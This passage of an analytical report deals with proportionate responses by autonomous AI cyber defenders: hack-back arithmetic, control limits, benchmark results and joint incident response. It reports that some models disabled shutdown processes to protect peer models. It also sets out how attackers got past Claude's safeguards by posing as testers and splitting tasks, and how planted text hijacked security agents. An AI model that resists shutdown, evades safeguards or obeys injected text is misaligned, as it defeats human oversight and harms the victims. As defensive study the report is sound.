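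*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts its method for writing exclusions from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under declared conditions. A defender's conditions would cover which systems it may touch, when it may act, how sensitive the data is and which responses it may use. In the paper's example, a company's defender may isolate a test machine autonomously but may never revoke every credential in the organisation at once. If it lacks current information about planned maintenance, it may only advise. Strong signs of ransomware, backed by a recent integrity check, can temporarily allow it to isolate a machine in live use. An attacker who could fake those signs could get live systems shut down, so such exceptions should be few and expire quickly.

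Estimating effects means comparing what happens if the defender acts with what happens if it doesn't. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test in which an agent must justify its choice by the effects on data security, availability and business continuity, cite evidence such as log records, and predict the consequences of doing nothing. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defender that tries each measure on a simplified copy of the network, to see whether one failure sets off others, and writes a script for undoing the measure. Both methods suit the defender's own network, but the insurer cannot build a copy of a hospital's network that it has never seen.

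Two measures can be equally effective and still do very different amounts of harm. In the *Airlock* (2026) experiments, a group of AI agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. When the researchers corrupted a booking, the model that read it adopted the error in every run. Without containment, the agents then sent wrong lamp commands and announcements. Both levels of containment tested stopped these completely after the alert, but one kept clearly more of the service running than the other. A defender that checked only whether the fault had stopped would have rated them equal.

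Sometimes no permitted measure is enough, as when the insurer could not stop the pharmacy's hijacked agent from forwarding stolen claims. The defender should then use the best permitted measure and pass the rest of the problem to a person, rather than go back to measures it has excluded.

The last step is easy to neglect because nobody gets an alarm when a threat ends, so a block should lapse unless somebody renews it. Kang and colleagues also want organisations to rehearse undoing each measure. If a rehearsal fails or recovery takes too long, the defender loses its authority to use that measure until it passes a new test.

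### An expected-harm formula

A simple formula can compare the measures that survive the exclusions. The value of a measure is

V = p(A − B) − (1 − p)W − C.

- p is the probability that the target is correct.
- A is the harm that the measure averts if the target is correct.
- B is the harm it does to bystanders even then.
- W is the harm it does if the target is wrong.
- C is what it costs in either case.

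For the sake of the example, leave hack-back on the list. Suppose a block averts 70 units of harm if the target is correct and always costs 1 unit. Its value is 70p − 1. Hack-back averts 90 units and harms bystanders by 20 if the target is correct, but does 200 units of harm if it is wrong. Its value is 70p − 200(1 − p). (All these numbers are invented.)

Both values contain 70p, so hack-back is better only if 200(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p must exceed 0.995.

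| Probability that the target is correct | Value of the block | Value of hack-back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 29.8 | −81.2 |
| 0.90 | 62.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.99 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| 0.995 | 68.65 | 68.65 |
| 0.999 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The 0.44 in the top row is the chance that an agent that failed both tests in the earlier example of a detector and a decoy was hostile.

Listing the alternatives matters as much as the arithmetic. Compared only with doing nothing, hack-back looks worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.74. At p = 0.75, a defender that omitted the block from its list might therefore hack back for an expected gain of 2.5 units, when the block had an expected gain of 51.5.

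The threshold also depends heavily on how well the block works. If the agent keeps returning from new addresses and the block averts only 40 units of harm, hack-back becomes the better option at about 0.865. A defender considering hack-back should therefore try to improve its block first.

Even these thresholds permit hack-back too easily, because they treat blocking and hack-back as alternatives, when in practice the defender can block first. If hacking back after the original, effective block raises the harm averted from 70 to 90 units, the extra 20 units of benefit only offset the 20 units of harm it does to bystanders. Hacking back then has no net benefit even if the defender is certain of the target, and any doubt makes it a net loss in expectation.

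The probability of a correct identification, p, is also likely to be lower for a break-in than for a block, because a defender can recognize a harmful session without knowing who owns the machine. A very high p is difficult to prove, because a defender would need about 600 correct identifications in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it errs less than once in 200.

### What the sum leaves out

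The formula requires every harm to be measured in the same unit. If the insurer counts one unit for each $10,000 lost, it must also decide how many units to give a missed dose of insulin, and that choice may determine the result. It is safer to rule out a countermeasure that poses a real risk to someone's health, unless the attack itself endangers lives.

Unknown dependencies are a problem because the 200 units of harm for a wrong target is an average, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose 99 in 100 mistaken break-ins do 2 units of harm each, and the other disables something vital and does 19,802. The average is still 200. After 50 such mistakes, a defender would have about a 60% chance of never having seen the disaster. If it hadn't, it would estimate the harm of a mistake at 2 units, and the formula would favour hack-back whenever p exceeded 0.5.

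Adding up gains and losses also lets benefits to others offset a wrong done to one person. Many rights do not work this way. A surgeon may not take a patient's kidney without consent, even to save somebody else's life. At p = 0.999, the break-in comes out ahead by 0.8 units under the formula, but Himma would allow someone to infringe an innocent person's right only for a significantly greater good. A defender could require a wider margin, but the machine's owner would still have had no say. This is another reason to deal with break-ins in the first step rather than in the sum.

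The formula is most useful for choosing among permitted measures, such as a 15-minute block, a longer block and a decoy. Mistakes in these choices are small, and the defender can see their effects on its own network and correct its estimates.

### One error, thousands of copies

A human guard who misjudges a visitor makes one mistake. Software that misjudges a visitor can make the same mistake everywhere it is installed.

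Suppose 5,000 companies use the same defender, and each copy makes one decision a day with a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake. If the copies err independently, about five make a mistake on an average day. If they share a flaw that only an unusual event triggers, there may be no mistakes for 999 days and 5,000 on the next. The formula gives the same expected harm in both cases. But 5,000 mistakes at once are much worse than five a day, because there are not enough repair staff, spare systems or alternative suppliers for all the companies.

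Shared errors can make even a mild measure disproportionate. A supplier loses little if one insurer wrongly blocks its agent for 15 minutes. If all 5,000 companies are its customers and their defenders block it in the same minute, the supplier cannot do business, even though each copy correctly estimated the harm of its own block at one unit. Kang and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as evidence that security software can itself disrupt services. A faulty update caused that outage, rather than a mistaken judgement about a threat, but it too spread because many organisations depended on one product.

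Adding a second AI to check the first may help less than it seems. Two checkers that each miss one error in 100 will both miss the same error only once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in 100 times if they share all their weaknesses, in which case the second adds nothing. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, warns that a monitor built on the same model family as the system it watches may have the same vulnerability.

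The vendor is best placed to notice a shared error, since each customer sees only its own copy. It could count how many copies have acted against the same target and, once the count reaches a set limit, require a person to confirm any further action. A real mass attack would also reach that limit, so the vendor would need staff who can tell an attack from a shared error within minutes. The vendor should also release each new version to a few customers first. The formula includes neither precaution, because each copy calculates only the effects of its own action.

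### Margulies's margin of tolerance

In 2020, Margulies proposed giving states a "margin of appreciation" if they take four precautions with their autonomous cyber agents. A state would then get some tolerance if the effects of its response exceed the proportional limit.

| Precaution | What the state must do where feasible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Map an adversary's networks in advance, by espionage if necessary | The mapping may itself be an intrusion |
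| Coordination | Use several methods or systems, including one that watches the main agent | Similar systems can share errors |
| Repair | Provide patches to those it has harmed | Rivals may not want to share technical details |
| Review | Have independent experts investigate mistakes, then correct the agent | Neural networks are hard to explain |

Margulies infers, partly from the 1978 arbitration between the United States and France, that a response may somewhat exceed the original injury. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles, and the tribunal did not find this "clearly disproportionate". A response still may not damage a markedly more important interest, and its effects should generally be temporary and reversible.

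Reconnaissance is the most troubling precaution. In one of Margulies's examples, a country called Arcadia hides malware in the government networks of its rival Pacifica. The malware monitors those networks, keeps Arcadia from blaming a third country by mistake, and can launch a matching response if Pacifica attacks. But if every government did this, each would have armed agents inside its rivals' networks in peacetime, and a government that found one could not tell whether it was a precaution or preparation for an attack. The insurer can lawfully take a similar precaution by asking its suppliers in advance what their agents do.

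The case for coordination is stronger. Margulies points to the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft, in which software relied on a single sensor that exaggerated the risk of a stall. More sensors would have shown that the reading was uncertain. But a second opinion helps only if somebody has to act on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* records a case in which one agent correctly identified a compromised server and objected that another had been isolated instead. The agent that received the objection replied that it could not authorise a change of target, and the wrong server stayed isolated.

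The team described in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) already had the right answer, so the failure was one of authority.

The margin rewards care only if it is limited to harm a state did not intend. Suppose the original injury was worth 100 units and the margin allows up to 120. One state takes every precaution, aims to do 80 units of harm and unexpectedly does 110. Another takes the same precautions but aims for 120. Excusing the first state's excess rewards its care, but if the margin also covers the second state, it simply raises the limit by a fifth. Margulies would apparently cover both, since the proposal lets a victim of repeated small attacks deliberately exceed their total by a reasonable amount.

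Margulies argues that a strict limit would force victims to aim below it, leaving them with responses too weak to change the attacker's behaviour. But victims with imprecise tools should aim low, just as a driver with an unreliable speedometer should stay well under the speed limit. A strict limit also gives victims a good reason to make their tools more precise.

The people harmed may also get nothing from this arrangement. In a footnote, Margulies concedes that repair is the least practicable of the four precautions and suggests that the other three might be enough to qualify for the margin. Dropping repair would remove the only precaution that directly helps an innocent third country whose systems the response has damaged.

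Two other parts of the proposal encourage care, and neither needs a margin. If a feasible precaution would halve the harm to civilians without reducing the benefit, Margulies would treat the avoidable half as excessive. If a state cannot map a network and cannot be reasonably sure that its agent will be precise, using the agent anyway would count as evidence of a violation. A more sceptical paper, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, argues that autonomous systems currently seem unable to establish that a state is responsible or to limit their response to what is necessary and proportionate. If so, precautions cannot justify leaving those judgements to the agent.

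Kang and colleagues offer a better model of how care should count. Their "safe harbor" has seven conditions, including declared limits, independent testing, tamper-evident logs and rehearsed ways to override the defender. They say it provides only evidence of whether an organisation took due care, not automatic legal immunity. In one of their scenarios, a defender detects files being renamed in bulk during an approved data migration and isolates a server, which disrupts a service for customers. The organisation passes on logging, human oversight and recovery, but fails the audit because nobody had notified the defender of the migration, so the safe harbor no longer covers that automated response. A state's precautions could work the same way, reducing blame for an honest mistake without raising the limit or cancelling the duty to compensate.

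### Experiments on models' judgement

Tests of AI defences often measure how many attacks the defences stop but not what else they disrupt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations do not report how often a defence wrongly flags legitimate behaviour. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 do test restraint, or at least knowledge of the rules that require it.

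Models answer most test questions about those rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military doctrine. The best models averaged 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%. One question asks for the main constraint on a strike that is likely to kill 15 civilians and offers a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rule against excessive harm, so a model can choose it without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

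In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to recommend actions in 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions that tested legal compliance, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B in 31%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of violations. Compressing the small model to run on cheaper hardware cut its compliance to 7.5%, which matters for any defender that has to run on limited local equipment. The models broke rules mainly because they failed to notice that the rules applied, so giving a defender an explicit list of constraints may help. The scores should be treated with some caution because the three AI judges were also among the nine models tested.

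Restraint can also weaken over time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played the countries involved. All three models chose some civilian targets. The average civilian-casualty score of their actions rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. These are older models, but the pattern is a reason to fix a defender's limits at the start of an incident and not let it revise them later.

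The closest test to the insurer's situation is *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026). Four models each investigated 40 simulated intrusions and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. The attacker was also a language model, but it could choose only among the permitted steps of a fixed plan.

| Defender | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of its first action |
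|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against the wrong targets. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. Barnes concludes that the models could detect attacks but lacked restraint.

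Barnes's scoring system also shows how much the weights matter. A correct action earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point, so acting raised the expected score whenever the defender was more than one-third sure. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest overall score despite acting wrongly in 65% of incidents. The models had not trained on this score, but a defender trained on it might learn to act hastily. Barnes warns that the overall score is not enough to decide whether a model is ready for use.

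Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, put AI agents on both sides of 23 contests. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, but they also kept their services fully available in only 23.9%, so more than half of the successful repairs came with some loss of service. The contests penalised that loss, but a careless repair could harm only the defender's own team's services.

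A cautious model can make the opposite mistake and dismiss real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, asked language models to dismiss false alarms in a simulated corporate network. They removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks they saw. Canale then had fixed rules decide which alarms the model could close. In three simulations, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks the rules left for it to judge, but it dismissed four in three new simulations. The rules still helped a good deal, which supports keeping the firmest limits outside the model.

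A defender might also be reluctant to stop another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested sometimes protected another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The paper's experiments did not involve a defender under attack, so they are only weak evidence that a defender would hold back.

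None of these experiments tests whether an AI defender can act proportionately against another agent. The experiments by Barnes and by Balassone and colleagues had AI on both sides, but neither measured harm to the attacking agent's owner or to outsiders. The decoy tests by Roh and colleagues measured whether attacking agents fell for the decoys, and the military tests concern conventional targets. A proper test would give the defender some power over simulated machines outside its network. Some of those machines would have innocent owners and hidden dependencies, and some of the intruding agents would be hijacked or malfunctioning. The test would score the harm to each party separately and record whether the defender stopped when the threat ended.

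## Who authorises the action and how organisations respond together

The insurer can authorise its own system to block the thief's agent, but it has no authority over the rented server, the hospital's computer or the account through which the agent reaches its language model. Stopping the agent altogether usually takes several organisations, each acting on the part it controls.

### The order of a joint response

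The victim should block the agent as soon as it has reasonable grounds, and then work through these steps with the others.

| Step | Who acts | What software can do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The victim or the host | Flag sessions and combine weak warnings | Judging unusual cases |
| Preserve evidence | Whoever holds the logs | Copy the logs and protect the copies | Deciding which private data to share |
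| Alert the host | The victim | Send times, addresses and sample requests | Answering the host's questions |
| Suspend the agent | The host | Pause one session or credential briefly | Banning an account |
| Call in public authority if suspension fails | The victim or the host | Assemble the file | Any decision to enter someone else's system |
| Notify those affected | The victim and the host | Send a first warning | Explaining what the agent took or damaged |
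| Repair | Each owner, on its own systems | Replace credentials and restore backups | Confirming that the intruder has gone |
| Review | Everyone involved, ideally with outsiders | Build a timeline | Finding mistakes and changing the limits |

Responders collect evidence early because later steps can destroy it. If the cloud company deletes the rented server, it may also delete the instructions that would show whether the agent was hostile or hijacked. It can avoid this by pausing the server and copying its memory before deleting anything.

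The alert should contain no more private data than the host needs. An insurer that sent its full logs to a foreign cloud company could leak some of the medical claims it was trying to protect.

Software can send an alert within seconds, but somebody at the host has to act on it. The insurer should find out in advance how the large hosts accept urgent reports, and decide how long it will wait before going to the police. An hour might be reasonable while a block is working, but not if the attack endangers lives.

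### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored the group.

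The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A host that checks one request at a time will struggle to notice such an attack, and Anthropic noticed this one only because the activity went on for so long.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data. Anthropic also improved its software for detecting misuse and began work on an early-warning system for autonomous attacks. It published its account on November 13, about two months after it first detected the campaign.

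Anthropic's choice to ban accounts during its investigation was probably better for the victims, because waiting would have let the thefts continue. But such bans can warn the attackers, who may then switch to accounts that the investigators haven't found. Anthropic did not publish when it banned the first account or sent the first notice, so it is hard to judge how long the victims remained exposed.

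The bans alone could not end the intrusions. In one case, Claude created a hidden user account on a victim's system, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Only the victims could remove that access, so the notices were at least as important to them as the bans.

Ten days is also far too long for some attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A host therefore needs a quick, temporary pause it can use on suspicion, as well as a permanent ban after an investigation. It can do both without knowing who the attacker is. The procedure in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* puts attribution before disruption, but only where the evidence allows it.

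### Why suspension is narrow, and when it fails

A suspension takes effect on the host's own service, so nobody has to break into a machine. It stops one customer's agents wherever they are attacking, without affecting others who share their network addresses. The host can lift a mistaken suspension.

Even a single account is sometimes too broad a target. Criminals whom Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had stolen an API key, a secret code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Banning the account would have punished the customer whose key was stolen. If the host instead cancels the key and issues a new one, the thieves lose access and the customer's own agents can soon resume.

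How much a host can do depends on where the model runs. If the attackers use a developer's commercial service, the developer can cut them off. If they run a downloaded open model on a rented server, the developer can't cut them off, but the cloud company can stop the server. If they run the model on their own hardware, no host can suspend it, and the victim must rely on its own defences and whatever the police or a government can do.

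Attackers can also get round a suspension by using models from several developers. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the group that attacked the Mexican government agencies used OpenAI's models alongside Claude. If only one developer suspends such a group, it may be able to continue with the other developer's model.

The method that Anthropic described in 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigates, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software, such as PentAGI, that reproduces much of it. A host that finds one group using the method should therefore warn other companies.

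### A standard for alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for these warnings, the Agent Security Alert Standard. Much of what they want in the standard reflects their criticisms of Anthropic's 2025 account. Anthropic named Claude Code but not the model version, gave no evidence for its attribution to China, and did not explain how it had calculated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A government considering a countermeasure would need that evidence.

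Under the standard, an alert would list the affected platforms, the severity of the threat and the available remedies. It would also identify the exact model, describe the software that directed the agents, and explain how the attackers bypassed the model's safeguards. Hosts would report any hijacking of other agents. This would help protect bystanders, because readers would know that some of the agents they encounter may belong to innocent companies.

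Security alerts have traditionally listed network addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give these low priority because a capable agent can change them quickly. The 2026 cases support this. For example, a Russian-linked group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Attackers find it harder to change their methods and tools, so the standard would focus on those.

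The alerts would be public, so organisations too small to join a formal sharing scheme could read them, but so could attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest adapting the timing rules for disclosing software flaws, under which a researcher normally tells the manufacturer before the public. A host could warn victims and other hosts at once, then publish the full alert after they have had time to act.

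An alert would give its readers no new powers. The standard would be voluntary at first, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues are unsure whether companies will adopt it. They want industry groups to write it quickly and established standards bodies to take it over later.

### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

A host can write an alert only after it recognises an attack. If attackers split an attack across several companies, each company may see only a harmless-looking fragment. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would combine the fragments.

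| | Alert standard | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A host's finished analysis of an attack | Data on agents' behaviour, possibly raw and in near real time |
| Who supplies it | AI developers and other providers of agent services | AI developers, cloud companies and outside partners |
| Who receives the results | Anyone | Members, affected organisations, national response teams and industry bodies |
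| What recipients may do | Protect their own systems | Protect their own systems, and coordinate suspensions |
| Main danger | Attackers read it and adapt | It exposes private data or spreads an error |

The proposal builds on two existing schemes. Google launched the Global Signal Exchange in 2024 to fight online fraud. It has grown from 40 million to more than 700 million signals, about 60% of which were new to the organisations that received them. In an American programme called CRISP, electric utilities install devices that send data about their network traffic to a central team. The programme covers about 70% of the North American electricity market.

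These schemes are good evidence that companies will share data on a large scale. But the utilities in CRISP share data about their own networks, while AI developers would share data about their customers, possibly including chat logs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest techniques for analysing such data without handing it over, and acknowledge that companies may withhold data unless the law protects them from privacy and competition claims.

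The exchange's power to act is the least developed part of the plan. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want it to coordinate action against hostile agents but leave the legal and technical requirements to later research. The safest arrangement would give the exchange no power of its own. It could tell a cloud company which customer to examine, and the company would decide whether to suspend that customer. If suspension failed, the exchange could take the case to a government. A group of large financial firms has already worked with US Cyber Command in this way to disrupt attacks on their industry.

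Sharing signals also spreads mistakes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case in which attackers fed the web domains of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those domains. A false report to the exchange could lead every major host to suspend an innocent company on the same day. Members should therefore treat a shared signal as a reason to check their own logs, or at most to pause an agent briefly. The exchange should give suspended customers a quick way to appeal.

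### What can be authorised in advance

In September 2026, Baldoni proposed a rule for dividing authority between companies and governments. Governments would define in advance when a provider may intervene. The provider could then take narrow, reversible steps on systems it controls, such as revoking access, suspending an agent or putting it into a safe mode. If stopping the agent required more than that, public authorities would take the lead. Entering the systems of an adversary or a third country would need government authorisation.

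Baldoni points to Microsoft's help for Ukraine in 2022. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, Microsoft detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks, alerted the government and sent out new protections through its own security service. Microsoft could do this with infrastructure it controlled.

A company rarely needs government permission to block traffic on its own network. Advance authorisation matters more to hosts, which run other people's work on their machines and may fear being sued for suspending the wrong customer. But a reversible step can still do lasting harm, as pausing the pharmacy's ordering agent at a bad time would. Governments that adopt Baldoni's rule should therefore also require hosts to consider what depends on an agent before pausing it.

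*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) explains how an organisation could write down such limits. It focuses on power grids, where a defender may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds but official procedures take minutes. The paper proposes an "autonomy envelope", which lists the actions a defender may take without asking and the equipment it may never alter. The envelope also sets a time limit that only a person can extend and specifies a safe state for the defender to return to if something fails.

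Yazdinejad and colleagues add a rule for when the defender must call a person. It must do so if

t > T, or c < C, or r > R, or x > X.

Here t is how long the action has lasted, c is the defender's confidence, r is the estimated risk and x is the effect on outsiders. The capital letters are limits the organisation sets in advance.

Suppose the insurer sets them at 15 minutes, 40% confidence, $10,000 of possible losses and one outside organisation. The defender calculates a 44% chance that an agent is hostile, and a block would cost one supplier about $500. It can block the agent for 15 minutes without asking. If the agent then returns from many addresses at one cloud company, blocking the whole range would affect more than one outside organisation, so the defender must ask first. If nobody answers, it keeps to the narrower block. (All these numbers are invented.)

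Exceeding any one limit triggers the call, so high confidence cannot offset harm to outsiders the way it can in an expected-harm formula. This makes the rule a useful check on the formula.

One of the proposed triggers seems too strict. Yazdinejad and colleagues would involve a person whenever the defender uses deception, but a decoy on the insurer's own network is among the defender's mildest measures. The trigger makes more sense for planted text that could stall an agent on someone else's machine.

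Limits set in advance also change who is responsible for a mistake. If software isolates a substation in milliseconds, no operator chose to do it. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that responsibility may be spread across designers, vendors and operators. An organisation can reduce this problem by having a named manager sign the limits. Its logs should link each action to the evidence behind it, the software version and the rule that permitted it.

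### Automatic containment products

Many companies already let software isolate their machines. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, that began when somebody opened a malicious file. Microsoft's Defender product cut the computer off from the network 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The decision took 102 of those seconds. At 300 files a second, an agent could have copied about 38,000 files before the cutoff, so the insurer would also need a faster block on its storage server.

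The isolation affects only the compromised workstation and ends automatically after a set time, or sooner if staff end it. Customers can exempt particular devices from automatic containment, although Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. A hospital would still have good reason to exempt computers that keep patients alive.

Microsoft reports, based on data from real use, that its containment actions have a precision of at least 99%, meaning that up to one in 100 could be a mistake. Because attacks are rare, this is a much stronger claim than saying that the system catches 99% of them.

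The precision figure excludes attacks the product misses, and a wrongly isolated spare laptop counts the same in it as a wrongly isolated payroll computer. The figure is also the vendor's own, and researchers who evaluate such products have noted differences between what vendors claim and how the products behave.

Microsoft runs new detectors in audit mode to check their decisions before releasing the detectors widely. Organisations should do the same with an AI defender before giving it any power to act. Enriquez (2026) warns in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* that attackers can trigger automatic containment to lock out legitimate users.

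### Approving each action

An organisation could instead require a person to approve every action, but people tend to stop reading frequent requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of the requests they see, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

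In a controlled study, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and inserted a dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, partway through each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which software checks the commands instead, caught it 89% of the time.

Auto mode also wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of those in which the agent had gone too far, according to earlier Anthropic tests cited by Resilient Cyber. Anthropic warned at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

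These results come from the company that sells the product and concern programmers' commands rather than decisions to cut off a supplier. Still, security staff also face long runs of false alarms, so they are likely to suffer the same fatigue.

| | Approval of each action | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Usual delay | Minutes or longer | Seconds or less |
| Typical failure | Someone approves without reading, or answers too late | The limits do not fit the situation |
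| Who answers for a mistake | The person who approved the action | The person who signed the limits |
| Best use | Rare, serious actions that are hard to undo | Frequent, small actions that are easy to undo |

The harm from waiting depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. If the thief's agent copies 300 files a second, it will copy 90,000 files in the five minutes an analyst takes to approve a block. If the agent is already blocked and the analyst is considering whether to ban the supplier permanently, the same delay does almost no harm.

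The attackers in the 2025 campaign divided the work in a similar way. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results before approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. A defending system could likewise act immediately within its limits and ask for approval rarely enough that people still read the requests.

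In a related argument about military systems, the Modern War Institute holds that commanders will not be able to use an autonomous system confidently in combat unless they can limit what it may do.

### Guardrails for entering other people's systems

The American programme of August 2026 requires written approval for each operation. Just Security proposes eight additional guardrails for operations that use AI.

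| Purpose | Guardrails |
|---|---|
| Check the system before use | Test it on realistic simulated networks; have senior officials certify that it is fit for use and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and inform congressional committees of each decision |
| Keep control while it runs | Monitor it in real time; build in ways to restrict it or shut it down, and train operators to use them |
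| Limit the targets | Act only where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk |
| Hold people responsible | Keep tamper-proof logs; strengthen penalties for negligence, recklessness and breaches of contract; report operations that exceed their limits |

Control during the operation is especially important because the officials who approve it cannot foresee everything the agent will find. Monitoring helps only if the person who sees a warning has a duty to act on it. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff received an alert about their test agents but let the test continue.

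None of the eight guardrails requires a company to notify or compensate an innocent owner whose machine it damages. If the owner learned of the operation, the logs could help them prove a claim.

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations by the most capable agents. It compares this to existing American rules for covert action. The agents in question can match the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months, so the recommendation might not cover many smaller operations.

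According to Digital Watch's *New Washington initiative targets legal frameworks for collective cyber defence*, Tonya Ugoretz of the consultancy PwC has called for clearer liability rules so that cyber operations would not need case-by-case authorisation. Standing permission is reasonable for actions on a company's own systems, where it can see and reverse the effects of a mistake. It is much harder to justify for breaking into someone else's systems, because the official who reviews the operation may be the only person outside the company to consider who else uses them.

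## Hijacked defenders and escalation between defenders

A list of approved actions limits what a defender may do, but an attacker may still influence when it acts and against whom. The attacker can take over the defender with planted text, or feed false evidence to a defender that is working normally. If the target has a defender too, a single mistake can start an exchange that neither organisation wanted.

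### Why attackers target defenders

An AI defender is a valuable target because it has wide access and constantly reads text that attackers have written. The insurer's system can search every server's logs, lock staff accounts and disconnect machines. It must also open suspicious emails, examine unknown programs and read whatever intruders send it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes the same combination in agents generally, which process data and instructions while acting directly for a user.

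Hijacking an invoicing agent gives a thief access to invoices, but hijacking the defender could let the thief open the claims store, delete the evidence and lock out the staff who are trying to respond. The thief might do even better by getting the defender to treat the theft as an approved backup, because a defender that does nothing attracts no attention.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the American government and an AI agent played China in a crisis over Taiwan. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten possible targets. The agent began with ports. By its third move it was attacking undefended AI logistics software, including the software's inputs, access keys and permissions, and the procedures by which people approve its actions. One game played with tokens cannot show that such an attack would succeed,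 but an attacker that looks for the least protected part of a network may well end up attacking the defender's own permissions. CSIS recommends constraining what agents are permitted to do.

### AI Now's finding

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, demonstrated a hijacking of this kind in *Friendly Fire*. The hijacked agents, built by Anthropic and OpenAI, were checking outside software for security problems, a common defensive job. Text planted in the material under review could make an agent run an attacker's commands on its user's machine, and the existing safeguards did not prevent it.

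AI Now argues that developers cannot fix this within the model, because current models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. The demonstration shows that a hijacking is possible, but not how often one would succeed. For a defender, even a low success rate is a problem. If one planted text in 1,000 works, and a defender reads 1,000 of them in a day, the chance that at least one works is

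1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

(These rates are invented, and the sum assumes that each attempt is independent.)

AI Now advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence at all. It also warns more narrowly against any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, or while its output informs security decisions. That last condition would rule out even a defender that only recommends blocks. This seems too strict, since a mistaken 15-minute block does little harm and a defender isn't much use unless it can read hostile text.

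A defender that reads attackers' text should not be able to run commands of its own choosing, create accounts or change its own limits. Its owner should assume that it will occasionally be hijacked, and consider what an intruder could do with each of its powers. The power to hack back is very dangerous because a hijacked defender could use it to attack strangers in its owner's name.

### Provoking a strike on a bystander

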